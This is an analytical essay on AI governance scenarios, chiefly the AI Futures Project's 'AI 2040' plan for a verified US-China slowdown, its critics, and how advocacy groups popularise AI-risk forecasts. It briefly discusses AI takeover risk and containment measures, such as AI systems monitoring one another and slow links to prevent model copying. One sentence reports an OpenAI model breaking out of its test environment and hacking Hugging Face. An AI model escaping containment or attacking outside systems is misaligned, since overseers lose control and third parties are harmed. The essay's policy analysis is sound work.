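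Supporters of central control could make the same complaint about Kapoor and Narayanan, who call such policies "extraordinary" interventions. They apply the term to a measure that restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Requiring a licence to sell explosives meets the first two criteria, yet most people find it unremarkable. Supporters would probably say that democracies already restrict dangerous materials to a few supervised laboratories without becoming dystopias, and that courts and inspectors could supervise AI companies too. The developers whom Aguirre opposes are also unlikely to agree that curing diseases with AGI makes the future less human.

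The vocabulary is still changing. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry to leave the "default path" and opposed a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams. Calling the present course a default makes it sound as if nobody chooses it, but companies such as Meta decide every few months to train a larger model. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), also opposes a handover, but objects that ruling one out is not a plan. He argues that strong forces would push towards a handover once superintelligence existed, and that every known alternative looks worse in some way. Harris's narrow path has the same weakness, since he defines it mainly by the two outcomes it avoids.

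## Scenarios written to test and promote a policy

To expose gaps like the one in Harris's narrow path, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that people who recommend a policy write a plausible, detailed story in which it succeeds, and notice where the story stops being plausible. This "scenario scrutiny" examines a single plan, whereas scenario planning explores many futures. In July 2026 the group published the story of its own plan, *AI 2040*.

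### Where a proposal breaks down

The writer repeatedly asks what happens next, and whether everyone in the story is doing the best they can for themselves given what the others are doing. The second question stops the writer from having a company or a government behave well for no reason.

One of the group's examples is legal liability for AI companies, which Harris and Aguirre both recommend in some form. The example starts at the point in *AI 2027* where OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind. It adds an American law, passed in 2026, that makes developers strictly liable for harm. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would give up the company's lead. The law may have prevented a few risky product releases earlier, but it hardly affects this choice. Agent-4 has not yet harmed an outsider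 who could sue, and no courts would remain to hear a case if it took over.

A supporter of liability can reply that this is the wrong story. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI products, courts will still be able to award damages afterwards, and that prospect gives developers a reason to prevent the harm. The supporter can also say that the law was only meant to solve part of the problem. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies, but then asks for a scenario in which the law makes the difference, along with how likely that scenario is and how much the original story had to change to reach it. Aguirre can answer this more easily than Harris because Aguirre combines liability with caps on computing power, which would restrict OpenBrain before anyone was harmed.

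Other proposals fail earlier. Some are "applause lights", appeals to values that nobody opposes, and "power matched with responsibility" is close to one. A plan to beat China to AGI doesn't cover what the United States would do with a lead of perhaps a year. Retraining programmes rely on moving displaced office workers into manual jobs, which works only until automated researchers solve robotics.

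The best evidence that the method is useful comes from the group's drafts. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, a problem that an abstract argument for an agreement could easily have missed. It went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology, and moved verification up its list of present-day priorities.

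A reader of the post objected that real leaders do not follow their countries' interests, and that an insult from Xi Jinping could change American AI policy overnight. The method allows a character to act against self-interest if the writer explains why. But a writer who always chooses the sensible move will produce a scenario that is more orderly than reality.

### The agreement in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tells the story of "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Thomas Larsen led the work on the scenario, and his co-authors were Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as basically arms control. Each country could take the time it needs to make AI safe without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

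In the story, AI is the main issue in the American election of 2028. The new president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029, and China accepts. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that Chinese leaders share many American worries about AI and know they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed summary by a Japanese consultant, describes how the two governments spend the first year counting chips because neither trusts the other. The largest buyers declare their purchases first. Within a year, every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly $18 million worth of chips, has accounted for its chips. Inspectors at first cannot trace about 1 percent of sales. They find half of those chips with the help of satellite images, and the governments offer cash and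 an amnesty for the rest.

Meanwhile, all new training stops. Companies may still run their existing models, but only in data centres with devices that confirm nobody is training a new one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that limiting the connections between chips would make training extremely inefficient. A data centre could then still run existing models for customers, but would be nearly useless for training new ones.

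Research resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- Buy time: developers slow down whenever regulators need longer to be confident that a system is safe.
- Total research transparency: companies publish almost everything about how they train AI, though customers' conversations stay private.
- Diffuse AI broadly: with the methods public and sprints forbidden, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
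- Reversibility: governments steer progress towards bigger data centres instead of better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm.

Reversibility also requires a way to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails, an arrangement the team calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country can disable the other's new chips remotely. In case that fails, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China builds its own in Canada. In a crisis, the owners would destroy their chips rather than let a rival take them. The race would then restart with roughly the computing power of 2029.

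By 2035 AI equals the best human experts in every field, and developers, who do not yet fully trust it, hold it at that level. AI systems from different companies watch one another, and the data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Billions of AI copies work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. In 2040 regulators let developers proceed carefully to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived around 2030.

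### What the team recommends and what it predicts

The AI Futures Project recommends carrying out Plan A but says it does not expect this to happen. The effects that follow in the scenario are predictions. Astral Codex Ten separates recommendation from prediction differently. In its account, the writers stipulate that America makes good choices, while every other country follows its own interests. China's acceptance is therefore a prediction of what it would do if the United States offered this particular deal.

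The chapters set before 2029 are also close to a forecast, and events can test them. Hamamoto reports that Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and that in 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget.

After 2029, recommendations become harder to separate from predictions. The United States holds presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and each new administration has to decide whether to stay in the deal. The predicted pause at expert level and prosperity of the 2030s therefore depend on Plan A plus eleven years of mostly good American decisions, which is a much stronger condition than signing an agreement.

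The scenario's boldest predictions are economic. American output grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and countries later agree to cap growth at 100 percent a year. Fees on chips and robots pay for a dividend to every American adult. In July, Astral Codex Ten put the dividend at $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. By October, according to Hamamoto, the scenario had it starting at $45,000 in 2032 and reaching about $1 million in 2035. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that any realistic scenario could include 50 percent growth in one year. The team replies that it is unsure of the numbers but confident that AI will transform the economy. The core of the agreement doesn't depend on the growth forecast, since inspectors could count chips just as well in a world with 5 percent growth. Pethokoukis's criticism weakens the claim that slowing down would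 cost people little more than it weakens the case for inspections.

The scenario's dates are already doubtful. The team chose 2030 for fully automated AI research because it was Larsen's median when the project began, though Kokotajlo expected it sooner. In the branch without a deal, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in mid-2030. By November 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had moved their medians for that milestone to 2027. If they are right, an agreement in 2029 would come after the research explosion it was meant to prevent. The team said it wanted a deal soon because nobody knows how much time is left, but the story does not show how governments would reach one in a year.

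### Plans B, C, D and S

The story branches in 2029, when the president can choose among five plans. They differ mainly in how much time they buy and at whose expense. One of the scenario's supplements, by Lifland, splits Plan C in two and gives estimates for most of the plans, which Hamamoto reports:

| Plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
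|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China slow down together and verify it | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | American regulation slows the companies, without sabotage | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
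| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments halt the development of more capable AI for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

The takeoff here runs from an Automated Coder to AI that could take over. The two outcome columns give Lifland's medians, assuming someone attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range among five of the six authors. All five consider Plan D the most likely. Larsen gives it 50 percent, Kokotajlo and Dean 30 each, Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25.

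Two interviews support the ranges for Plans A and D. Lawfare's host gave Kokotajlo's original odds as 15 percent for Plan A and 30 percent for Plan D, which fit the table. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, gives the authors' estimate as 5 to 20 percent for "Plan A (or something like it)", a slightly broader event than Plan A alone.

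In July, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. About a thousand employees of AI companies then signed a petition for the power to slow development. By August, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for Plan D to 20 percent. Plan A gained only 3 of the 10 points that Plan D lost, so the other 7 must have gone to other responses.

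Lifland says he is not at all confident in the precise numbers, only in the conclusion that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, the table implies that its chance once a takeover has been avoided is 58 percent (42/72) under Plan A, 56 percent under Plan C+ and 40 percent under Plan D. These estimates suggest that Plan A's lead over C+ comes almost entirely from keeping control of AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people worried only about a few leaders gaining too much power should also be excited by Plan A. He may be right, but the estimates provide little support for his claim when the alternative is good domestic regulation.

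The authors also disagree about how dangerous the alternatives are. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a misaligned takeover in the Plan C story at about 70 percent, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20 percent. The authors' estimates for Plan A range from 19 to 30 percent. Someone who shares Greenblatt's view of Plan C would have to justify a treaty with China largely as a way to prevent war or dictatorship.

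### Whether the deal would last

According to Astral Codex Ten, the main risk of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the two countries suspended the arrangement in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If an agreement has a 7 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that it lasts eleven years is 0.93¹¹, or about 45 percent. For an 80 percent chance, the annual risk would have to be about 2 percent.

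Cheating is the more technical worry. Alexander reports the team's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China could benefit from cheating without winning in secret, because signing the deal would already slow the United States. This is a good reason for China to sign but a weaker reason to cheat, since discovery could end the deal and restart a race in which China was behind.

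Other readers feared the monitoring itself, and one called it more frightening than superintelligence. Plan A would leave customers' conversations as private as they are now, but the pressure to monitor smaller computers would grow as chips and algorithms improve. Alexander concedes that a deal between governments that distrust each other would stop working once a university's equipment could train a dangerous AI. He also concedes that preventing improvements in chips and algorithms entirely might require authoritarian measures. He sees this as another reason to finish within a few decades.

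Tabletop exercises add some evidence. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group had run about 100, of which about ten began by assuming that both governments had informally agreed to something like Plan A. Those ten went much better on average than the rest. But in roughly two of them, the players limited computing power without making research transparent. They learned little about alignment for several years, then a new American administration removed the limits and misaligned AI took over. In another exercise, the AI was aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

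These exercises start after the hardest political step, so they are no evidence that the two countries would agree. The players' judgements about AI also determine much of what happens. The exercises are more useful as a list of ways to fail. One of these is a change of administration, which doesn't cause failure in the published story because America chooses well.

### Computing power as dry tinder

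Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought worries that Plan A would make a broken deal more dangerous than no deal. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the new data centres to firewood piled up inside a city. In the story, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The team estimated that ten times as much computing power would make a takeoff about five times faster. A takeoff that would have taken a year would therefore take about 15 days (365/5²) in 2033 and about 14 hours (365/5⁴ days) in 2040.

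Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess, that ten times the computing power would triple the speed. At that rate, the year would shrink to about 41 days in 2033 and four and a half days in 2040. This would still leave governments very little time to react, so Davidson's argument does not depend on the higher estimate.

The team answers that both sides would destroy the new data centres if the deal failed. Davidson doubts that they could detect a violation and respond within days, and doubts even more that they would want to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Here, an attack on the cheater's data centres is the punishment, and the cheater can retaliate in kind. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between a race in which both countries kept their data centres and an exchange of attacks that destroyed most of the new ones on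 both sides. An attack would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could quickly replace the lost data centres and would by then make up most of the physical economy.

China would lose more from this in relative terms. Davidson notes that under the deal in 2040, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that would survive. China might therefore hesitate to carry out the threat, and American leaders would know it. This seems to be the weakest part of Plan A. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it is hard to imagine a parliament agreeing to it.

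He would prefer to limit new hardware first and let algorithms improve slowly. That would leave less computing power available. Governments could add data centres later if that proved safer, but it would be very difficult to persuade anyone to demolish existing ones. However, better algorithms may be more dangerous than bigger computers. With plenty of computing power, developers can use inefficient systems that reason in readable English. Secret projects can also obtain software advances more easily than data centres.

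Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he was sympathetic to limiting hardware instead and thought the concerns were real. Neither side claims to be sure. Davidson's argument from flexibility is persuasive until someone shows that the two governments would really destroy their data centres. If engineers and diplomats could show that, the case for building more data centres would be much stronger.

### A longer halt

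Under Plan S, governments stop training more capable AI and ban research into better algorithms, while existing models stay in use. Hamamoto reports that the AI 2040 team is sympathetic to this plan and thinks it might be better than the team's own. Supporters can point out that Plan S is simpler, since regulators mostly have to say no. Under Plan A, regulators must repeatedly decide how capable a system they can safely allow, and a single mistake could be irreversible.

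The team chose Plan A mainly because it expects that a halt would collapse within a decade or so. Alignment research would have advanced less by then, because researchers would not have had more capable systems to study or to help with the work. Kokotajlo adds that companies working in the open can stay ahead of a secret project, which they could not do if all development had stopped. Plan A would also give people most of AI's benefits during the 2030s. He says he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable.

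Davidson's objection weakens this argument. If both deals collapsed after eight years, Plan A would leave better safety research than Plan S, but also perhaps hundreds of times more computing power for the race that follows. Whether that is preferable to a collapsed halt depends on whether the two sides would destroy their new data centres, so the choice between the plans depends on the same doubtful threat.

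### What slowing down would cost

Alexander accepts that holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, leading to poverty and early death. Delay also leaves more time for dangers that AI might help to prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He replies that Plan A would be slow only compared with an uncontrolled explosion. For example, someone who hopes for a cancer cure by 2050 loses nothing if expert-level AI can provide one by 2035.

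That reply assumes that AI is about to become enormously powerful. Someone who expects ordinary progress, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would see the policy as giving up a year of new training runs and accepting permanent inspections to protect against something unlikely. Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and none of this matters much. It would still matter somewhat, because governments could have slowed AI development before they learned that he was wrong. They could limit the harm from an unnecessary pause by making it easy to lift, but the easier it is to lift, the less rival governments will trust each other to maintain it.

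Forethought's Davidson raises a different concern, that Plan A could end in a worldwide dictatorship. The plan publishes American algorithms and lets China nearly catch up in computing power, so China would be in a much stronger position if the deal broke down. He still judges that the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

### A strange document for politicians

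The AI Futures Project announced the scenario as "the least bad plan we currently know of". A commenter on the announcement replied that superintelligence sounds absurd to an ordinary presidential candidate, and that politicians would not connect AI with China unless they already accepted the group's picture of a race. The commenter also wondered why no president in the story takes over the AI companies, since promising to do so might be more popular than promising a treaty.

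The team knew parts of the plan were odd. According to Alexander, it moved the auction of galaxies out of the main text to avoid putting off Washington readers. In September, shortly before Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, it added a one-page summary for policymakers. Readers of that summary can support better chip tracking without having an opinion about the year 2040.

In a broader defence on 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that people in Washington are good at judging what is possible now but not what will be possible after AI has changed things. Alexander appeals to Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises, when the ideas already available matter most. This is a reasonable argument for publishing a plan early, but not for favouring this plan over any other. Alexander presents the plan as a "floor" that politicians' own proposals ought to beat.

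Richard Ngo also criticised the plan and objected that describing a race with China helps to create one. He thinks a race that ends with everyone losing control should not be called a race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right, but that the team wanted to start from what policymakers already believe.

### What a success story can show

The AI Futures Project compares a success story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client would be foolish to hire a builder who has no blueprint, but a blueprint alone is not enough reason to hire one. The comparison may overstate how well a success story can be checked, because nobody can calculate whether China would accept a treaty the way an engineer can calculate whether a building will stand.

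If one plan in five is good, and a skilled team could write a convincing success story for 95 percent of good plans and 70 percent of bad ones, then a finished story raises the chance that a plan is good from 20 percent to only about 25. A failed attempt should lower it to 4 percent. Failures are therefore more informative than successes, but readers rarely see the failed drafts. The group's account of the missing verification technology is valuable partly because it lets readers see such a failure.

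Because *AI 2040* was published in enough detail to criticize, outsiders also found a gap that the writers had left after months of work. Nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. Kokotajlo came to regret this, and told Lawfare that strong domestic rules would probably come first and make a deal more likely. In response, the team proposed options in August that, as Hamamoto describes them, include a temporary pause on improving the most advanced systems, a minimum share of computing power for customers and safety work, and a rule that companies may automate research only with models at least nine months old.

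A stricter test would have someone other than the authors choose the opposing moves. Kokotajlo gives the example of the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one of the Japanese navy's war games, the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the attacking force. The planners dismissed this result because they assumed the Americans would not know about the attack. The Americans did know, and they won the battle. A war game is useful only if the planners are prepared to accept a loss. For Plan A, this would mean starting the game before the two governments agree and having China played by someone who doubts that it would agree.

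Rival plans have had less of this treatment. *AI 2040* includes short stories about Plans B, C, D and S, but advocates of Plan A wrote them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that negotiations fail in the stories of B, C and D because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. In Plan A's story, the president makes that concession. The team could answer that a race with mutual inspections would no longer be much of a race. But an advocate of strong domestic regulation would probably write a better version of Plan C+ than its critics have, perhaps one in which China copies the American rules without a treaty.

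Some other groups have begun to write their own scenarios. Kokotajlo welcomed "Europe 2031", which *AI 2027* inspired. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had used scenarios to look for weaknesses in AI bills before the group gave the practice a name. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog suggested testing proposals for a halt, including one by the campaign group ControlAI. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience would also be a good one to test. Its supporters could describe a year in which a freely available model helps someone attempt a biological attack, and work out which defences exist by then, who paid for them and what happens if one fails.

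## How advocacy organisations bring scenarios to the public

The AI Futures Project added a one-page summary to *AI 2040* for policymakers, but most voters will not read even a page about the future of AI. They are more likely to hear about a scenario second-hand, in a talk, film or advertisement from an advocacy organisation (a group that tries to change public opinion or policy). Scenarios tend to get shorter with each retelling, and the probabilities are often cut first.

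The Center for Humane Technology, the American group behind Tristan Harris's TED talk, is a good example because it writes few scenarios itself and mostly brings other people's warnings to the public.

### From social media to AI

Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded the Center in 2018 to campaign against products that capture people's attention at the expense of their wellbeing. All three appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, the 2020 Netflix documentary that made the group widely known. About 38 million households watched it in the first month, though Netflix then counted any household that played at least two minutes. According to Harris's speaker biography at the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, more than 150 million people have watched it in total.

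According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, people working in the AI industry brought their concerns to the group in early 2023. On 9 March, days before OpenAI released GPT-4, Harris and Raskin spoke to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco. In the introduction to Harris and Raskin's *The Ai Dilemma*, a speaker compares the moment to a phone call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944, then tells the audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI.

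The Center for Humane Technology posted the recording of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) on YouTube on 5 April. In the description, it encouraged viewers to consider calling their political representatives to ask for hearings on AI risk. The talk thus reached people who could act on it before it reached people who could put pressure on them. The Center also briefed governors and their staff.

The recording has had 3.6 million views, which is a lot for a long talk about AI risk but small compared with the audience for *The Social Dilemma*. The Center for Humane Technology says on its home page that its work has reached hundreds of millions of people. Most of them must have come for its warnings about social media. The Center did this with little money. In 2024 it had 17 staff and spent $6.3 million, against an income of $3.6 million.

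### What shared knowledge is supposed to achieve

The Center sums up its theory of change as "clarity creates agency". In the TED talk, Harris distinguishes between saying that a dangerous race is inevitable and saying that it is difficult to stop. If every company believes that another will build a dangerous system anyway, each sees nothing to gain by holding back, so the belief helps to cause the race. Harris wants to replace that belief with common knowledge that the present path is unacceptable.

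An example shows why he asks for common knowledge and not just private agreement. Suppose each of five companies gets a payoff of 10 if all five stop, 6 if it races, whatever the others do, and 0 if it stops while another races. A company should stop if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that the other four will. If it gives each of them a 90 percent chance of stopping, independently, the chance that all four stop is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, so it stops. At 85 percent each, the chance is about 52 percent, so it races. A little doubt about one another is therefore enough to keep the companies racing, even though all five would prefer to stop together.

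In this example no company gains by cheating, but real companies may think they would. Raskin answers this in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, a 2026 podcast interview. He expects the United States and China to cooperate out of self-interest rather than goodwill, once their leaders see that the winner of the race would own a system nobody can control. If he is right about the technology and leaders believe it, there is nothing to gain by cheating.

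The same interview contains a good reason for doubt. According to Raskin, people inside the companies already believe they are racing towards a cliff. They plan to get as close to the edge as they can, use the power they have gained to stop everyone else, and then stop themselves. They can all know that the race is dangerous, and know that the others know it, and still carry on because each expects to stop in time. So they would also have to agree that nobody can be trusted to stop at the edge, which is a much more contentious claim than that there is a cliff.

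Later events offer a partial test. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) describes how the company heads who warned about their own technology in September 2026 also called for a pause. By early December they had not paused. Raskin could fairly say that a few months is a short time and that governments have never seriously tried. He suggests locking delegates from 100 countries in a hotel for six weeks until they produce an agreement.

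### Whether the precedents fit

Harris offers his three precedents as evidence that clarity of this kind can lead countries to act.

The nuclear test ban only partly fits his account. In the 1950s, scientists found radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth, and public alarm helped push the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain into the treaty of 1963. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and the superpowers carried out hundreds more. France and China did not sign. The world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled over the next two decades. A 1996 treaty bans all tests and created the monitoring network that Harris admires, but it has never entered into force. Public pressure ended the part of the arms race that was poisoning the public, but most of the rest continued out of sight. If voters demanded a ban on releasing dangerous AI models, companies could likewise keep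 building them for internal use.

Embryo editing is a weaker precedent. The United States and China restricted it separately, under their own laws, although Harris says they coordinated to prevent it. Their scientific academies held a joint summit with Britain's in 2015. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. Countries also had little reason to race. Parents can avoid most inherited diseases by screening embryos, and any military benefit would take twenty years to arrive because the children would have to grow up first. AI companies, by contrast, earn billions from the technology they would have to restrain.

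The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best of the three because it worked. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Public awareness mattered, but it also mattered that only a handful of companies made the chemicals and that the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and governments later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply, so joining soon cost less than refusing. This suggests that AI campaigners need a substitute that companies can sell and a penalty for countries that refuse to join, as well as an informed public. Aguirre's Tool AI is an attempt at such a substitute.

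Raskin also cites *The Day After*, an American television drama about a nuclear war that about 100 million people watched in November 1983 (Raskin gives the year as 1982). Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Raskin credits the film with creating the common knowledge that led to the "Reykjavik accords", but Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev left their 1986 summit in Reykjavik without an agreement and signed a missile treaty the following year. Gorbachev had come to power after the film aired, which explains the treaty at least as well. The film may have helped, but it is hard to know how much.

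### How a forecast travels

The published version of Harris's TED talk ends with a list of further resources, which shows how material passes between groups. The first is *AI 2027*, a forecast that makes the danger concrete. Another is a page by ControlAI, a campaign group founded in Britain, with steps for contacting legislators in Britain and the United States. A reader could go from the talk to the forecast, and then to a letter to a member of Congress, in a few minutes. ControlAI used the name "A Narrow Path" before Harris did, for a 2024 plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Harris doesn't propose such a ban in the talk, so the letter might ask for more than he did.

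The list introduces *AI 2027* as an insider's exploration of what happens "as frontier AI labs reach AGI and superintelligence over the next few years". This wording treats the arrival of superintelligence in that period as certain, though the forecasters thought it might well take longer. A single blurb does little harm, but many readers will not have read the scenario itself.

In July 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a video retelling of *AI 2027*, which drew several million views within months. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the New York Times bestseller list. The middle part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes and kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events will unfold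 that way, but they do claim to know the ending, much as one can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. Their forecast therefore needs support other than the story, and flaws in the story do not refute it.

A documentary is the most indirect of these routes to the public. According to Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, the film-maker Daniel Kwan was impressed by *The Social Dilemma* and by Harris, whose warnings about AI helped lead him to produce *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. The film opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* notes that it divides its time between believers such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and critics such as Harris and the linguist Emily Bender, so it does more than repeat the Center's message.

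In the film, Harris says he has friends working on AI risk who think that "their kids won't see high school". He gives no names, number of friends or probability, so nobody can check this as a forecast. The *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* on RogerEbert.com repeats the remark and then tells readers that people who know far more than the readers do fear for their children's lives within the next decade. This attributes to experts in general a fear that Harris attributed only to some of his friends, a misreading that was easy to predict.

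The Center for Humane Technology used the release to start a campaign. Its *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday* asked supporters to bring friends, use a discussion guide afterwards and join "The Human Movement". Harris has compared the film to *The Day After*, according to Netflix Junkie's *'The AI Doc' 2026 Draws Inspiration from 'The Day After'*, but the new film's cinema audience was far smaller. The film took $1,271,825 in America, about half of it in the opening weekend, according to The Numbers' box-office page, *The AI Doc*. At roughly $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 people, or one for every thousand Americans who watched *The Day After*. The film reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May, as When to Stream's *THE AI DOC* (2026) reported, so the final audience will be larger. But the point of the comparison was that viewers knew everyone else had seen the same thing, and people who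 watch at home in different weeks don't know that.

### Adverts about childhood and work

The Future of Life Institute has more money and aims at a wider public. Its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, drew more than 30,000 signatures. In late 2025, hundreds of well-known people, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, backed its call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In February 2026 it began an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", which cost more than the Center for Humane Technology spent in all of 2024.

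The adverts leave superintelligence in the background. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, quotes one narrator asking whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and another saying that the hands that built America must build what comes next. Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, the Institute aimed the adverts at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

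Campaigners have good reason to start with what voters already worry about, and the harm to Garcia's family was real. But the support they win is hard to interpret. A voter who wants chatbots kept away from teenagers has not endorsed a ban on superintelligence, although the same organisation may cite that voter as supporting both.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Institute helped to organise, has the same ambiguity. Its signatories include the Center for Humane Technology, ControlAI and the protest group PauseAI, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious organisations. They agreed on 34 principles, including labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Max Tegmark, the Institute's chair, told reporters that the world is on a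 path called the "race to replace" and that the declaration offers a better one. He had asked readers of *Life 3.0* to choose among twelve futures, but the campaign presents only two, one of them attractive.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a petition page by Ekō, an online campaign group that wants to make this the largest public campaign on AI in history. Ekō accuses billionaires "like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of treating everyone as test subjects, and lists energy bills, disinformation, surveillance and extinction together. Musk signed the Institute's 2023 letter before founding his own AI company.

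Some groups also test and tailor their messages. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington non-profit that started in 2025, ran a six-figure advertising campaign with different messages for different political audiences. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Aguirre co-founded and which has more than 50 member organisations, plans campaigns using "messaging proven to move people from concern to action". Companies and political parties do this too, and a true message is not much use if nobody hears it. But such tests select for what persuades people, so passing them does not make a scenario more likely to come true.

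### How a survey lost its caveats

The claim about AI researchers that opened "The AI Dilemma" comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 percent. The talk mentioned only extinction, not disempowerment.

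AI Impacts had also asked a different group of respondents how likely AI was to cause such an outcome for any reason. Their median answer was 5 percent, half the median for the question about loss of control. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the broader question should have produced a probability at least as high. The lower figure suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and were influenced by the wording. A speaker who cited the broader question would have had to give the lower figure.

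The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) recounts that the journalist Kara Swisher raised some of this with Harris after a version of the talk in New York. She pointed out that the figure came from a single question with about 150 answers in a survey that hadn't been peer reviewed. Harris replied that people shouldn't trust one survey. Weeks later, in a New York Times article he co-wrote, he used the figure again and asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. Aircraft engineers can base such an estimate on tests and crash records, but AI researchers have nothing comparable for extinction, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make them experts in forecasting its effects.

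Critics also left out a caveat. AI Impacts put the question to only a random subset of respondents, but the Daily Beast objects that just 3 percent of the 4,271 experts contacted answered it "at all". Most of the others never saw the question. The overall response rate, about 17 percent, is a bigger concern, because people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

Later evidence supports Harris's rough claim better than the evidence he had at the time. In a much larger 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. The speakers could have said "between a third and a half", which would have been a fair summary and almost as alarming.

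### Panic and moral panic

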